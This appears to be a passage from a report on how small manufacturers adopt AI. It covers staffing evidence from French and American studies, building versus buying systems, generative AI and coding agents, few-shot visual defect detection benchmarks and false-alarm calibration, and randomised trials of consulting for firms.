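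This method accounts for hiring in preparation for AI, but not for lasting differences between firms. For example, an owner who enjoys new technology may have hired a programmer in 2011 and bought an AI system in 2018 without the hire leading to the purchase.

Employing engineers may also change a firm's survey answer without changing its use of AI. The person responsible for ICT should fill in the French form, but in a smaller firm this may be the owner. An ICT engineer is more likely than an owner to know that a bought machine contains a trained model.

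### Manufacturers have hardly any

Among manufacturers, a share of ICT engineers ten percentage points higher was associated with AI use 1.8 points higher, about the same as in service firms. The margin of error runs from 7.6 points lower to 11 points higher. Fontanelli and colleagues correctly report that the effect in manufacturing is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a large effect.

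The estimate is so uncertain because French manufacturers employ few ICT engineers. They made up 0.54% of staff at manufacturers that used AI and 0.32% at those that did not. In a 40-person plant, that would be about one day a week of an engineer's time if the plant used AI and a little over half a day if it did not. But most plants of that size probably have no ICT engineer and a few have one or two.

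If the hypothetical machining shop hired one ICT engineer, ICT engineers would make up 2.5% of its staff. The French estimate for manufacturing implies that the shop would then be 0.4 percentage points more likely to use AI, from a base of about 9%. The margin of error runs from a 1.9-point decrease to a 2.8-point increase. Even at the top of that range, about 88 out of 100 such shops would still not use AI. If staff were the only obstacle, the increase should be much larger. The small estimated effect is consistent with the American plant data, where expertise made no visible difference at single-plant firms. However, the French estimate averages over firms of all sizes, and a first engineer at a small firm may matter more than an additional one at a large firm.

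Payroll records also leave out contractors, such as the one who looks after the machining shop's computers, because they are on another company's payroll. French ICT service firms employed about 270,000 ICT engineers in 2018, nine times as many as manufacturers did, and some of them presumably work in factories on contract. If contractors do most of the technical work, the figures would show little benefit from in-house engineers even where technical expertise is essential.

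Firms that ran ERP software, which keeps orders, stock and accounts in one system, were more likely to use AI whatever staff they had. In 2025, 41% of small EU firms and 89% of large ones used ERP, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*. For business-intelligence software, which analyses company data, the shares were 11% and 69%. A newly hired engineer would have little to work with in a shop without such systems.

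Industry differences do not fully explain the size gap. *AI, human capital and productivity* (Calvino, 2026) presents OECD results for 15 countries, mostly from surveys between 2019 and 2023. Firms with 250 or more employees were more likely to use AI than firms with 10 to 19 employees in the same industry, by between 5 percentage points (South Korea) and 37 percentage points (Belgium). Firms with ICT specialists and ICT training also used AI more.

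AI users were also more productive on average. After the researchers accounted for staff skills and other technology, the advantage remained significant in only two countries. This supports McElheran and colleagues' warning against crediting AI with gains from earlier investment. A small manufacturer that buys the software without the skilled staff and other technology is unlikely to get the same results.

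### AI specialists at listed companies

American research on AI staff mostly concerns very large companies. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, used 180 million job adverts to measure how often each skill appeared alongside core AI skills such as machine learning. TensorFlow, a tool for building models, did so 90% of the time, and Microsoft Office 0.3%. They then searched CVs for the 67 terms that best indicated AI work and counted the AI staff at 1,993 listed companies outside the technology sector.

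Companies that raised their share of AI staff by one standard deviation more than others between 2010 and 2018 had about 20% more growth in sales and 18% more in employment. They also registered more trademarks and product patents. Sales per worker and other measures of productivity did not change. Babina and colleagues conclude that AI helped these companies develop new products rather than make existing ones more cheaply. The link with growth was much stronger in companies that were already large.

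To test whether AI staff caused the growth, the researchers used the fact that companies tend to recruit from the same universities year after year. Some of those universities were strong in AI research before businesses wanted it, so companies that recruited there could later hire AI graduates more easily. This method gave a larger estimate, 32% on sales, although the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

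Little of this applies to a 40-person plant. AI staff made up 0.29% of employees at listed companies in 2018, and a plant with the same share would have about 0.1 AI specialists. A machining shop that cuts parts to customers' drawings has no products of its own to improve, and it rarely recruits from research universities. The search of CVs would also miss a controls engineer who installs a purchased camera and has never used TensorFlow. Even the median listed company did not increase its share of AI staff in eight years.

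Private companies also advertise for AI skills less often. Listed companies placed 38% of all job adverts but about half of the AI-related ones, so their adverts were roughly 1.6 times as likely to mention AI skills as those of private companies. The private group includes firms of every size, so the gap between listed companies and small manufacturers is probably larger.

A related paper, *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, is more useful for small firms because it examines the staff companies had before investing in AI. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found that companies that started with more highly educated workers, and more workers with science or engineering backgrounds, went on to invest more in AI. Existing staff may recognise uses for AI, or such companies may do more of the work that suits it.

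### What technical staff do during a project

Staffing records do not show what engineers contribute to an AI project. In a small plant, much of their work on such a project is ordinary engineering, beginning with the choice of problem. An engineer at the machining shop would check whether machinists record their hours before proposing a model that estimates them. *Assessing AI Adoption and Digitalization in SMEs* (Proietti and Magnani, 2025) surveyed 36 small Italian firms, mostly with a turnover under €3 million. More than half had no clear idea how AI could support their work, and only five used it. Commerce was the largest group in the sample, so these results illustrate the difficulty of choosing a problem but do not measure it for manufacturers.

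Managers who know enough about machine learning can also choose which problems to use it on. *AI Adoption and Firm Performance* (Alekseeva, Giné and colleagues, 2020), a preliminary study of job adverts, found that sales grew faster at firms seeking managers with AI skills, but found no robust link for firms seeking IT specialists with those skills. Growing firms may hire more ambitious managers, but the result still fits the idea that somebody who understands the business has to decide what the technology is for.

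The inspector can label pictures, but an engineer would first check that the labels are consistent, for example by having the inspector judge the same 100 pictures twice, a week apart. If ten verdicts change, the shop needs a clearer rule for borderline scratches before it trains a model. Connecting the machines takes an engineer longer, because they use three file formats and their readings are unlabelled.

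Judging vendors takes some statistics. An owner who looks only at accuracy could reject a useful inspection camera or buy a useless one. Suppose the shop makes about 1,000 pieces a week, 20 of them faulty, and a vendor offers a camera that is 97% accurate. A camera that accepted every piece would be 98% accurate. The vendor's camera catches 18 of the 20 faulty pieces and wrongly rejects 29 good ones. It may still be worth buying, because the inspector would have only 47 rejected pieces to check instead of 1,000, although two faulty pieces would get through.

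The trial also has to be long enough to estimate the catch rate reliably. If the camera catches 18 of 20 faulty pieces in one week, its true catch rate could be between about 70% and 97%. At 20 faulty pieces a week, a five-week trial would include 100, and catching 90 would narrow the range to between 83% and 94%.

Models can also get worse after installation, which engineers call drift. This can happen when a lamp dims, a supplier changes the steel, or somebody replaces the camera, as the food manufacturer described by Ji and colleagues did. If the machining shop's camera caught only ten faulty pieces a week instead of 18, rejects would fall from 47 to 39. Since rejects would normally vary by about seven from week to week, the change would be easy to miss, even though customers would receive ten faulty pieces a week instead of two.

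An engineer would check whether the camera system still catches faults by keeping a box of 20 pieces known to be faulty and having the inspector run them past the camera every Monday. If the number caught fell from 18 to ten, the inspector would easily notice. The check takes a few minutes a week and needs no special skill once set up. Small shops may therefore need an engineer's judgement at a few points in a project, such as the choice of problem, the trial and the design of checks, rather than a full-time specialist.

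### Building, adapting and buying

A firm that builds a system has its own staff write the software and train the model. A firm that adapts one starts with a commercial package or pretrained model and adjusts it, for example by training it further on pictures of its own parts. A firm that buys a ready-made system uses it more or less as delivered.

Most firms that use AI buy it from outside providers. In the French data, 9.6% of all firms had bought AI and 2.8% had developed it themselves. That means about 88% of AI users had bought some, 26% had built some and 13% had done both. Across the EU, 53% of firms using AI in 2021 had bought ready-to-use commercial systems, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises* (2024). The French share of buyers is probably higher partly because it also counts custom work bought from outside.

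Manufacturers that use AI also mostly buy it rather than build it. Inzonex's *How EU manufacturers use AI*, which draws on Eurostat data, reports that about 6% used off-the-shelf commercial AI in 2024 and fewer than 2% built their own. These are apparently shares of all manufacturers, so at least three times as many bought AI as built it.

Small firms that use AI are less likely than large ones to build it themselves, but the difference is modest. According to Spain's statistics office, INE, 22% of AI-using firms with 10 to 49 employees had AI developed by their own staff, compared with 33% of those with 50 to 249 and 34% of larger ones. Many of the small firms that build AI are probably software companies, so the figure for small manufacturers is likely to be lower. Small and large firms differ more in whether they use AI at all.

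Firms that buy machine learning systems need engineers less than firms that build them, but they still need some. In the French data, a share of ICT engineers ten percentage points higher was associated with a rate of buying about one point higher and a rate of building half a point higher. Because far fewer firms build, the proportional increase is roughly twice as large for building. The estimate for buyers is only borderline significant, and it pools all industries, so it may not hold for a factory buying a camera system.

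Other engineers are not an obvious substitute. Firms with a ten-point higher share of them were about 1.5 points less likely to buy AI. Perhaps mechanical and process engineers prefer to solve problems in other ways, or work in industries where vendors had little AI to sell in 2018. Calvino and Fontanelli (2023) also found that French firms that buy AI and those that build it rely on different kinds of skilled staff, and that the builders tend to be younger.

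A small manufacturer can buy some of the missing expertise with the system. The vendor's engineer can mount and connect the camera and train the system on the first few parts. But that engineer has a reason to recommend the vendor's product, so the shop still needs someone independent to run the trial. Hiring a consultant for a few days would be enough, provided the owner knows to ask for one. Either way, the shop also has to set aside some of the inspector's time.

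### Whether generative AI fills the gap

Generative AI might supply some of the missing skills. For *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms (normally those with fewer than 250 employees in OECD statistics) in seven countries in late 2024. Interviewers spoke to the person with the best overview of the firm's technology, often the owner. Of these firms, 31% used generative AI, ranging from 24% in Japan to 39% in Germany. A firm counted as a user even if only one person there used a chatbot.

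Among firms that used generative AI and had experienced a skill gap, 39% said it had helped compensate for the gap. Only 31% of the firms surveyed used generative AI, so at most 12% of all firms surveyed can have had that benefit. Of the firms that used it, 14% said they relied less on outside contractors, which is about 4% of all firms. These figures cover every industry and every kind of skill, so they include, for example, consultancies that no longer pay translators.

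Among firms using generative AI, 20% said it had increased their need for highly skilled workers relative to others, and only 9% said it had reduced it. Both effects can occur in the same firm. A chatbot can draft a lathe program for a machinist who has never written one, but a skilled machinist still has to check that the tool will not hit the clamp. Users named data analysis and interpretation among the skills that had gained most in importance. Half of non-users said they did not use generative AI partly because they lacked the skills, and no more than a third of users were training their staff.

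These are all owners' and managers' impressions. The OECD did not measure output or compare similar firms with and without the tools, and people who chose a tool tend to think well of it. Even so, few users saw generative AI as a replacement for employees, since 83% reported no change in how many staff they needed.

Experiments have measured the effects of generative AI on people doing set tasks, not on small plants. Calvino summarises a review of more than 80 experimental studies, which found gains in several fields. The gains depended on how well the task suited the technology, how expert the user was, and how far the user trusted the tool. A shop with no specialist may therefore gain less from a tool meant to replace one, at least on tasks where mistakes are hard to spot.

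Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs from plain-language instructions, came into wide use after the OECD's interviews. They could do much of the connecting work that used to need a programmer. The machining shop's estimator could ask one to combine past orders with machinists' recorded hours and train a model to predict the hours for new jobs. The estimator could then compare the model's predictions with the actual hours for the latest 100 jobs, without reading any code.

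The estimator might still miss problems in the data. If machinists forget to clock off on rushed jobs, the agent may leave those jobs out because their hours are missing. The model would then be trained and tested only on jobs that weren't rushed, so the test results would look fine while the shop kept quoting too little for rushed work. A good agent might point out the missing records, but somebody has to know that they are mostly rushed jobs. Agents also cannot mount a camera or fit a sensor to the oldest lathe.

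The French method could test whether coding agents replace specialists. Statistics offices already ask firms whether their own staff developed their AI, and payroll records show whether those firms employ ICT engineers. If agents are a good substitute, more small manufacturers without ICT engineers should start to report AI developed by their own staff, and the link between employing ICT engineers and building AI should weaken. A rise in chatbot subscriptions alone would not show this, because a firm can use a chatbot to write letters and still be unable to connect any of its machines to an AI system.

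## Technical tests: machine learning with little data

Engineers and coding agents can only work with the examples a plant has. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that a model can learn to spot many visible faults from a few photographs of good parts, so a lack of data limits inspection less than it used to. Small plants still struggle to predict machine failures and to find enough faulty parts to check that a model works.

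### Faults per design

Suppose the two firms from the break-even example both spoil 0.5% of their output. The shop makes 200,000 parts a year across 400 designs, so it makes 500 of each design and spoils 2.5 of them. The plant makes 5 million parts a year across ten designs, so it makes 500,000 of each and spoils 2,500.

The plant has 1,000 times as many faulty examples per design as the shop, although its output is only 25 times as large. The remaining factor of 40 arises because the plant makes fewer designs. The shop would have 100 faulty pieces of each design if it made only ten designs, and about 63 if it kept all 400 and raised its output to 5 million parts.

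These averages leave out a lot of variation. If faults occur at random, about 33 of the shop's 400 designs will have none in a given year, and more than half will have two or fewer. The faults will also be of different types. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the car-parts maker Valeo and the chipmaker Intel, notes that real products can have more than 20 types of fault, while most recent public test sets have four or five. With 20 equally common types, even the plant would have only 125 examples of each type per design.

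The shop does have nearly 500 good pieces of each design every year, so researchers have concentrated on models that learn only from good parts.

### Learning from good parts

PatchCore, a widely used method from 2022, uses a vision model pretrained on general photographs. The model divides a picture of a good part into small squares and converts each square into a list of numbers that describes its appearance, which the software stores. The software then converts a new part's picture in the same way and finds the closest stored match for each square. A square with no close match probably shows something that never appears on good parts, such as a scratch. The worst mismatch becomes the part's score, and the system flags the part if the score exceeds a threshold.

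This procedure needs no faulty parts, and better pretrained models have reduced the number of good ones it needs. *DuoAD* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used as few as one picture of a good part per product. It gave extra weight to squares that the vision model treats as important and added rotated copies of the picture to the store. Rotation can do harm, because an upside-down bracket may be wrongly fitted, so the software keeps a type of copy only if it still resembles the other pictures from the line.

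Researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen faulty part a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking 100%. The most common test sets are MVTec AD, which includes products such as bottles, metal nuts and carpet, and VisA, which is harder. *DuoAD* can be compared with *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* (2026), which tested with up to 16 good pictures, and *SubspaceAD* (2026), which also reports results with every good picture in the training set.

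| Method | Good pictures per product | AUROC on MVTec AD | AUROC on VisA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1 | 97.7% | 93.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | 4 | 98.6% | 95.5% |
| *Beyond Isolated Patch Matching* | 16 | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| *SubspaceAD* | All, usually hundreds | 99.2% | 98.2% |

Progress has been fast since 2023, when WinCLIP, a leading method, scored 93.1% on MVTec AD and 83.8% on VisA with one picture. On MVTec AD, a model given one picture now scores within two points of a model given all of them. The difference matters more than it looks, though. On VisA, a model given one picture ranks a good part as more suspicious than a faulty one in 6.8% of pairs, compared with 1.8% for a model given all the pictures. On Real-IAD, a larger set with 30 kinds of product, Tang and colleagues scored only 84.5% with one picture.

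Written descriptions can replace some of the missing pictures. In *Beyond CLIP*, Megahed and Chen (2026) tested two models, Jev and Clef-Flash, that answer multiple-choice questions about an image. They gave each model two pictures of good parts, two of faulty parts and a description of both classes. Jev classified between 75% and 100% of test images correctly in five manufacturing cases. It classified all 78 pictures of metal pans correctly but missed 40% of the faults in 3D printing.

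The wording of the descriptions made a big difference. For 3D printing, Megahed and Chen started with a generic description of a part without visible defects. After an AI agent rewrote it to mention thin strands, gaps and blobs of plastic, Jev's AUROC on the practice images rose from 59% to 78%. With better descriptions, Clef-Flash's accuracy at noticing missing staples on car pipes rose by 53 percentage points. Megahed and Chen suggest that an inspector who knows the likely faults might write a good description at the first attempt, but they did not test this.

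The models needed more than two pictures per class in most cases. In four of the five cases, the agent used another 48 labelled pictures of each class to improve the wording, and the researchers used 17 to 25 more to adjust the models' probabilities. A shop with 2.5 faulty pieces per design would take about 30 years to collect 75 of them. The pans needed only ten pictures per class in total, so this many are not always necessary.

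Jev cost between 6 and 35 cents per 1,000 images. At the higher price, checking the shop's 200,000 parts would cost about $70 a year. Models like this could remove most of the software cost that made custom vision systems unaffordable for small firms, although the camera, lighting and installation would cost about as much as before.

### Small tables

The machining shop's quoting data is a table of its 1,000 past orders, one per row. Rules of thumb disagree about whether that is enough. *Machine Learning Methods for Small Data and Upstream Bioprocessing Applications* (Peng, Khuat and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. One requires ten examples for each adjustable number in a neural network, so 1,000 orders would support a network with only 100 such numbers, which is tiny by modern standards. Another calls for 50 to 1,000 examples of each category. Peng and colleagues prefer to call a dataset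 small if it has fewer examples than the task typically needs, a number that depends on both the task and the model.

Pretraining gets around the ten-examples rule because the model's parameters are set before it receives any of the shop's data. TabPFN, a model first developed at the University of Freiburg, learned from millions of artificial tables, each generated by a different random rule linking the columns to an outcome. The estimator would give it past orders with known machining hours, plus the new order. The model then infers which of the rules from its training could have produced such a table and predicts the missing hours without further training.

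TabPFN suits a job shop with a thousand rows of data because it was designed for tables of that size. It can't make up for information that the columns leave out, such as how hard the metal was to clamp. Like any quoting model, it also needs the machinists' actual hours to learn from and to check its predictions.

### Sensors and machine failures

Failure prediction is harder for a small plant because every training example requires a machine to break, and the machining shop has only two or three spindle failures a year.

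A model that learns from healthy operation does not need examples of faults. *FactoryNet* (2026) describes a test in which a model learned to predict the effort of an industrial robot's six motors from its commanded positions, speeds and accelerations. The model flagged a run as suspicious when the measured effort differed from the prediction. After training on 948 healthy runs, it reached an AUROC of 83.2% on 1,174 other runs. The strongest older methods did better, but they used 130 signals instead of 24.

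The machining shop makes 83 pieces of an average design in a year, so it would need more than 11 years to record 948 runs of one part. A model that predicts load from commands can in principle learn from many designs at once, since a heavier cut should produce a predictably higher load. But the load also depends on the hardness of the metal and the wear on the tool, which the commands do not include, so the shop would have to record at least the metal used for every job.

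General forecasting models pretrained on large collections of time series are now available too. A shop could use one to forecast a vibration sensor's next readings and raise an alarm when the real readings differ. This requires no examples of failures and no further training. But a forecast based only on recent readings can't anticipate a switch to a tougher steel, so a shop that changes jobs several times a day might get alarms at every changeover. A bottling plant that runs one product all year would get far fewer. An alarm also shows only that something is unusual. To estimate how many weeks a spindle has left, a model needs records of spindles that wore out, and the most likely source is a machine builder with thousands of spindles in use.

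Simulated data is a poor guide to how well detectors perform in real plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, found that detectors with near-perfect results on a simulated process did worse on a real plant at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Artificial faults

When real faults are scarce, engineers can create artificial ones. The simplest methods paste patches of unrelated texture onto pictures of good parts and train a model to find the patches. More elaborate methods use image generators to draw scratches and dents.

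Baitieva and colleagues used VAD, a set of 5,000 pictures of one product with real production faults, to test three methods that train on artificial faults. The three had AUROCs of 57.7%, 69.7% and 79.2%, compared with 88.0% for PatchCore, which learns only from good parts. GLASS, the best of the three, is one of the methods that had scored above 99.9% on MVTec AD. Baitieva and colleagues attribute such failures to the difficulty of generating realistic faults for complex products, particularly faults that break a rule of assembly, such as a missing component. Image generators have improved since then, but a shop would still need real faults to check whether the artificial ones are realistic.

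Training on real faults did not help much either. Baitieva and colleagues trained two other methods on 1,000 pictures of real faulty parts, and their AUROCs rose only to 88.6% and 89.0%. This suggests that a shop with no pictures of faulty parts may lose less than its owner would expect. It does not prove that real examples are useless, because one of the two methods also trains on artificial faults, which may have misled it.

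Artificial variations of good parts are easier to get right than artificial defects, because anyone can judge whether a slightly darker picture still shows a good part, but it takes an inspector to judge an invented crack. In *SuperADD*, Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026) randomly brightened or darkened their training pictures by up to 20% so that the model would tolerate changes in lighting.

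### Building in what engineers already know

Physical knowledge can reduce what a model has to learn from examples. Suppose the machining shop's programming software calculates the cutting time for each job from the tool's path, and stainless-steel jobs take on average 30% longer than calculated. Individual jobs vary around that figure by 20 percentage points. With 16 past jobs, the shop could estimate the average overrun to within about five points, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of jobs. A model that had to learn machining hours from drawings alone would need far more than 16 jobs.

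Peng and colleagues recommend combining domain knowledge with data in biopharmaceutical plants, where each bioreactor run is slow and expensive and staff must take samples by hand for the most important measurements. In inspection, the useful domain knowledge is often where to look. *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) describes a system that uses a part's known shape and fixed position to limit the search to relevant areas, which improved accuracy and speed when data were scarce.

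Lee and colleagues caution that many manufacturing processes follow physical laws that are hard to build into a data-driven model. A cutting-time formula is easy to include, but the spread of heat through a weld is not. Somebody also has to supply the formula, so a firm using this method may need less data but is likely to need an engineer.

### From test sets to the factory

Most public test sets are easier than factory conditions. Their makers often damaged the parts on purpose in a laboratory and photographed them against plain backgrounds. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that replacing only the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures lowered scores by 1.7 to 16 percentage points, depending on the method.

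Some researchers also choose the threshold, or when to stop training, by what scores best on the test pictures. A factory can't do this, because it doesn't know in advance which parts will be faulty. Roming and colleagues set their thresholds from good pictures alone and submitted their results to organisers who kept the answers secret. They used MVTec AD 2, a harder set from 2025, and measured pixel F1, which compares the area a model marks as faulty with the true area. Their method scored 57.4%, the best result at the time, while PatchCore scored 3.7%. Pixel F1 is a strict measure, because it penalises a model for marking only half of a scratch even though the model has found the faulty part. These scores are therefore a poor guide to how many faulty parts would be missed.

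Baitieva and colleagues tested PatchCore on pictures they had blurred, shadowed or distorted with software, and on pictures of aircraft-engine blades taken after real changes in camera angle, light and background. In *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?*, Baeuerle, Khanna and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to find faults in MVTec AD and in ultrasound images of electronic components from the German manufacturer Bosch. They scored it with F2, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises missed faults more than false alarms.

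The closest match to a job shop is a test from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which makes specialised parts in small numbers. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment*, Szklarzewski, George and colleagues (2026) tested 19 methods that learn only from pictures of good parts. The pictures showed reflective metal parts and fell into three groups with different colouring. The researchers trained the methods on about 300 pictures from each group and scored them with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives good and faulty parts equal weight.

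| What changed | Method | Measure | Easier conditions | Harder conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public photographs to factory ultrasound | Gemini 2.5 Pro | F2 | 0.99 | 0.37 | Baeuerle and colleagues |
| Blur, noise, shadow and distortion added by software | PatchCore | AUROC | 91.6% | 74.4% | Baitieva and colleagues |
| Real changes in camera angle, light and background | PatchCore | AUROC | 71.9% | 70.3% | Baitieva and colleagues |
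| Familiar lighting to mixed lighting | SuperADD | Pixel F1 | 57.4% | 54.4% | Roming and colleagues |
| Best to worst colour group | PatchCore | Macro F1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | Szklarzewski and colleagues |

The largest drop came from a kind of image that was probably rare in the model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer models may do better, but ultrasound pictures of chip packages will still be rarer than photographs of bottles. An ordinary classifier that Baeuerle and colleagues trained on the Bosch images scored 0.82. The image set contained only 32 faulty pictures, so a few dozen local examples helped more than a powerful general model.

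In *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), two lighting changes in the MVTec AD 2 tests lowered the AUROC of one version of the model by 5 to 7 points, while others made almost no difference. A small shop can avoid much of this problem by putting the camera in a box with its own lamps. According to *Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing*, most real inspection stations produce sharp, high-contrast pictures with little variation, unlike public datasets. A test with deliberately bad lighting may therefore underestimate how well a model would perform at a well-built station.

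At Los Alamos, the results depended heavily on how the engineers prepared the pictures. Increasing their size from 256 to 448 pixels a side raised PatchCore's score on its worst group by 0.27. Removing training pictures that at least six of the 19 methods had flagged as odd raised that score by about as much, from 0.50 to 0.76, but lowered the score on PatchCore's best group from 0.82 to 0.72. Each group had only 49 to 58 test pictures, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Still, these choices, which require judgement, changed the scores more than the number of pictures of good parts does in most few-shot tests. Engineers need some faulty parts to find out which choice is better.

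Factory labels are also less reliable than those in a test set, which can make a model look worse than it is. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025), most of the apparent false alarms were real faults that inspectors had missed. The system missed 6 of 96 faulty parts.

Benchmarks also test drift poorly because, according to *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), they simulate sudden switches between products, whereas conditions on a real line change gradually. The usual remedy is retraining. According to *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), this requires expertise that factory floors rarely have and can take weeks or months in regulated plants. The paper proposes letting a quality engineer edit the store of good squares directly. If the system wrongly flags a good part,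 the engineer adds that part's squares to the store. If it misses a fault, the engineer removes the stored squares that most resemble it. This method would suit a shop that has a good inspector but no programmer.

### False alarms per shift

A fault detector with a high AUROC can still leave many parts to recheck. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested methods trained only on good parts, using images of real production faults. The best combination of method and imaging had an AUROC of 97.4%. At the threshold Deng set, it caught 70.7% of small, point-like faults and wrongly flagged 6.8% of good parts.

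Suppose the shop making 200,000 parts a year works 250 shifts. Each shift it makes 800 parts, four of them faulty. At Deng's rates, the system would wrongly flag 54 of the 796 good parts and catch about three of the four faulty ones. The inspector would recheck 57 parts, of which one in 20 would be faulty. At two minutes each, that would take nearly two hours, much less than inspecting all 800. But the system would miss about 290 faulty parts a year.

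A shop that cannot accept so many missed faults has to lower the threshold and recheck more parts. Baitieva and colleagues measured how many good parts a system could clear while missing no more than 2% of faulty ones. On VAD, PatchCore cleared only 16.5%, despite its AUROC of 88.0%, so the shop's inspector would have to recheck about 665 good parts every shift. Larger pictures again helped. Across three datasets, PatchCore cleared an average of 41% of good parts with pictures 256 pixels a side and 60% with pictures 512 pixels a side.

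Setting a reliable threshold takes more good parts than training does. One way is to score good parts that the model has not seen and use the highest score as the threshold. With n independent good parts, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1% is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches 299. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Deng calculates that 2,995 good parts are needed. The shop makes 500 pieces of each design a year, so it would need about seven months of production for the 1% rate and six years for the 0.1% rate. The plant makes 2,000 of each design per shift and could collect enough for either within two days.

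Small plants need this guarantee less, however. The 40-person machining shop makes about 81 good pieces of an average design in a year, enough to be 95% confident only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3.6%. At 200 pieces a day, that means at most about seven false alarms, which the inspector can recheck in 15 minutes. The same rate in the plant would produce more than 700 a shift.

Missed faults are a bigger problem for the shop, because it has too few faulty parts to measure how many its system misses. Deng repeated the test with three random selections of good parts. The AUROC hardly changed, but the share of point faults caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%. A shop with two faulty pieces of a design could not tell where in that range its own system fell.

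A vendor's demonstration may not show whether a system can locate faults either. Many systems colour the suspicious area of the picture, and a coloured patch over a scratch looks convincing. In one of Deng's tests, the method raised an alarm and marked the right place for 68.7% of faults. Deng also compared the marks with faults from other pictures, and the marks matched almost as often (68.0%) because the faults tended to occur in the same place.

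### Where data is still short

Lack of data is no longer the main obstacle to flagging visible surface faults on parts photographed in the same position under fixed lights. For a new design, a shop can take its reference pictures from the first few pieces in a batch, which the inspector checks anyway. This might help little with a batch of ten, since half the pieces would already be done, but it could save work on a batch of 200. Similarly, lack of data is no longer the main obstacle to quoting if the shop has recorded its actual hours.

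Missing components have probably moved into this group only recently. In 2025, Baitieva and colleagues knew of no freely available model that could detect such faults well enough for production. In the 2026 tests by Megahed and Chen, two general models were given a written description of missing pipe staples and classified 94% and 99% of pictures correctly. However, a fault that takes more words to describe, such as a bracket fitted the wrong way round on one of 400 designs, would need a new description for each design. Detecting a hole in the wrong place needs no training data, because a measuring machine can compare the hole's position with the drawing.

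Identifying the type of fault still requires examples of each type, as does predicting when a machine will fail. Analyzing unusual images such as ultrasound also seems to require examples from the plant itself, though newer models have yet to be tested on them. In all these tasks, a small plant with many products is at a disadvantage that money alone does not remove.

Every small plant has difficulty proving that its inspection system catches enough faults, whatever method it uses. With 2.5 faulty pieces per design, the shop has to test the system on faults from all its designs together. It has about 1,000 of those a year, which is plenty if it keeps the faulty pieces. The result would be an average, so it could be high even if the system missed nearly every fault on one design, such as a polished part that reflects the lamps. The inspector could reduce that risk by grouping the parts by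 metal and finish and testing each group separately.

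## Trials and evaluations of advice, training and subsidies

Governments try to help small manufacturers by paying for advice, training and part of the cost of equipment. It is hard to tell whether this makes firms more productive, because firms that ask for help differ from firms that don't. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning help at random. Most such trials have tested management advice, so their results apply only indirectly to machine learning.

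### Consultants in Indian textile mills

The best-known trial, reported in *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013), took place in the mills of 17 textile firms near Mumbai. The firms had about 270 employees on average, which is small by the American limit but not by the European one. An international consulting firm gave 14 randomly chosen plants five months of free help. It spent the first month diagnosing problems and the other four helping the plants adopt routines such as logging every fault in the cloth, tracking yarn stocks and servicing looms before they broke. Six control plants received only the month of diagnosis.

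Productivity in the 14 plants that received consulting rose by 17% in the first year, as quality improved and inventories fell. Within three years, their owners had opened more plants than the control firms had. The consulting raised annual profits by about $300,000 a plant and would have cost about $250,000 a plant at market prices, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

Twenty plants is a small sample, and weekly production records only partly make up for that. In a 2011 working paper, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues estimated the productivity gain at 11%. Either estimate could plausibly be right, but both are large for five months of advice.

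Bloom and colleagues concluded that the mills had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others doubted they would be profitable. This supports the view that at least some American plant managers who see no use for AI are mistaken. However, logging faults is cheap and suits almost any mill, whereas a camera system can lose money in a shop with low output even if the owner fully understands it.

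The trial is also relevant to the shortage of data. According to the 2011 paper, the treated plants used computers more because the new routines required them to collect and analyse figures. A mill that records the type, date and loom of each fault produces labelled examples through ordinary management. If the hypothetical 40-person machining shop did the same, the inspector would write down why the two pieces were scrap, and the shop would have usable records before it spent anything on AI.

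*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that when the researchers returned in 2017, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but were still better managed and performed better than the control plants. The most common reasons given for dropping practices were the departure of a manager and directors' lack of time. Practices had spread from treated plants to other plants of the same firm, but hardly at all to other firms. An independent shop therefore cannot count on picking up good methods from its neighbours. If it relies on a single capable inspector to run its camera system, it could also lose much of the benefit when that person leaves.

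### Advising several firms at once

Consulting at $250,000 a plant is too expensive for most small firms to buy or most governments to provide. In *Improving Management with Individual and Group-Based Consulting*, Iacovone, Maloney and McKenzie (2020) tested a cheaper version on 159 makers of car parts in Colombia. A third of the firms received one-to-one consulting, a third received it in small groups of firms, and the rest were a control group. The group version drew on agricultural extension, in which public advisers teach farmers together.

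Individual and group consulting both raised the firms' management scores by eight to ten percentage points. The Innovation Growth Lab's database of such trials lists the cost per firm as $28,950 for individual consulting and $10,500 for group consulting. Each percentage point of improvement therefore cost around $3,200 with individual consulting and $1,200 with group consulting.

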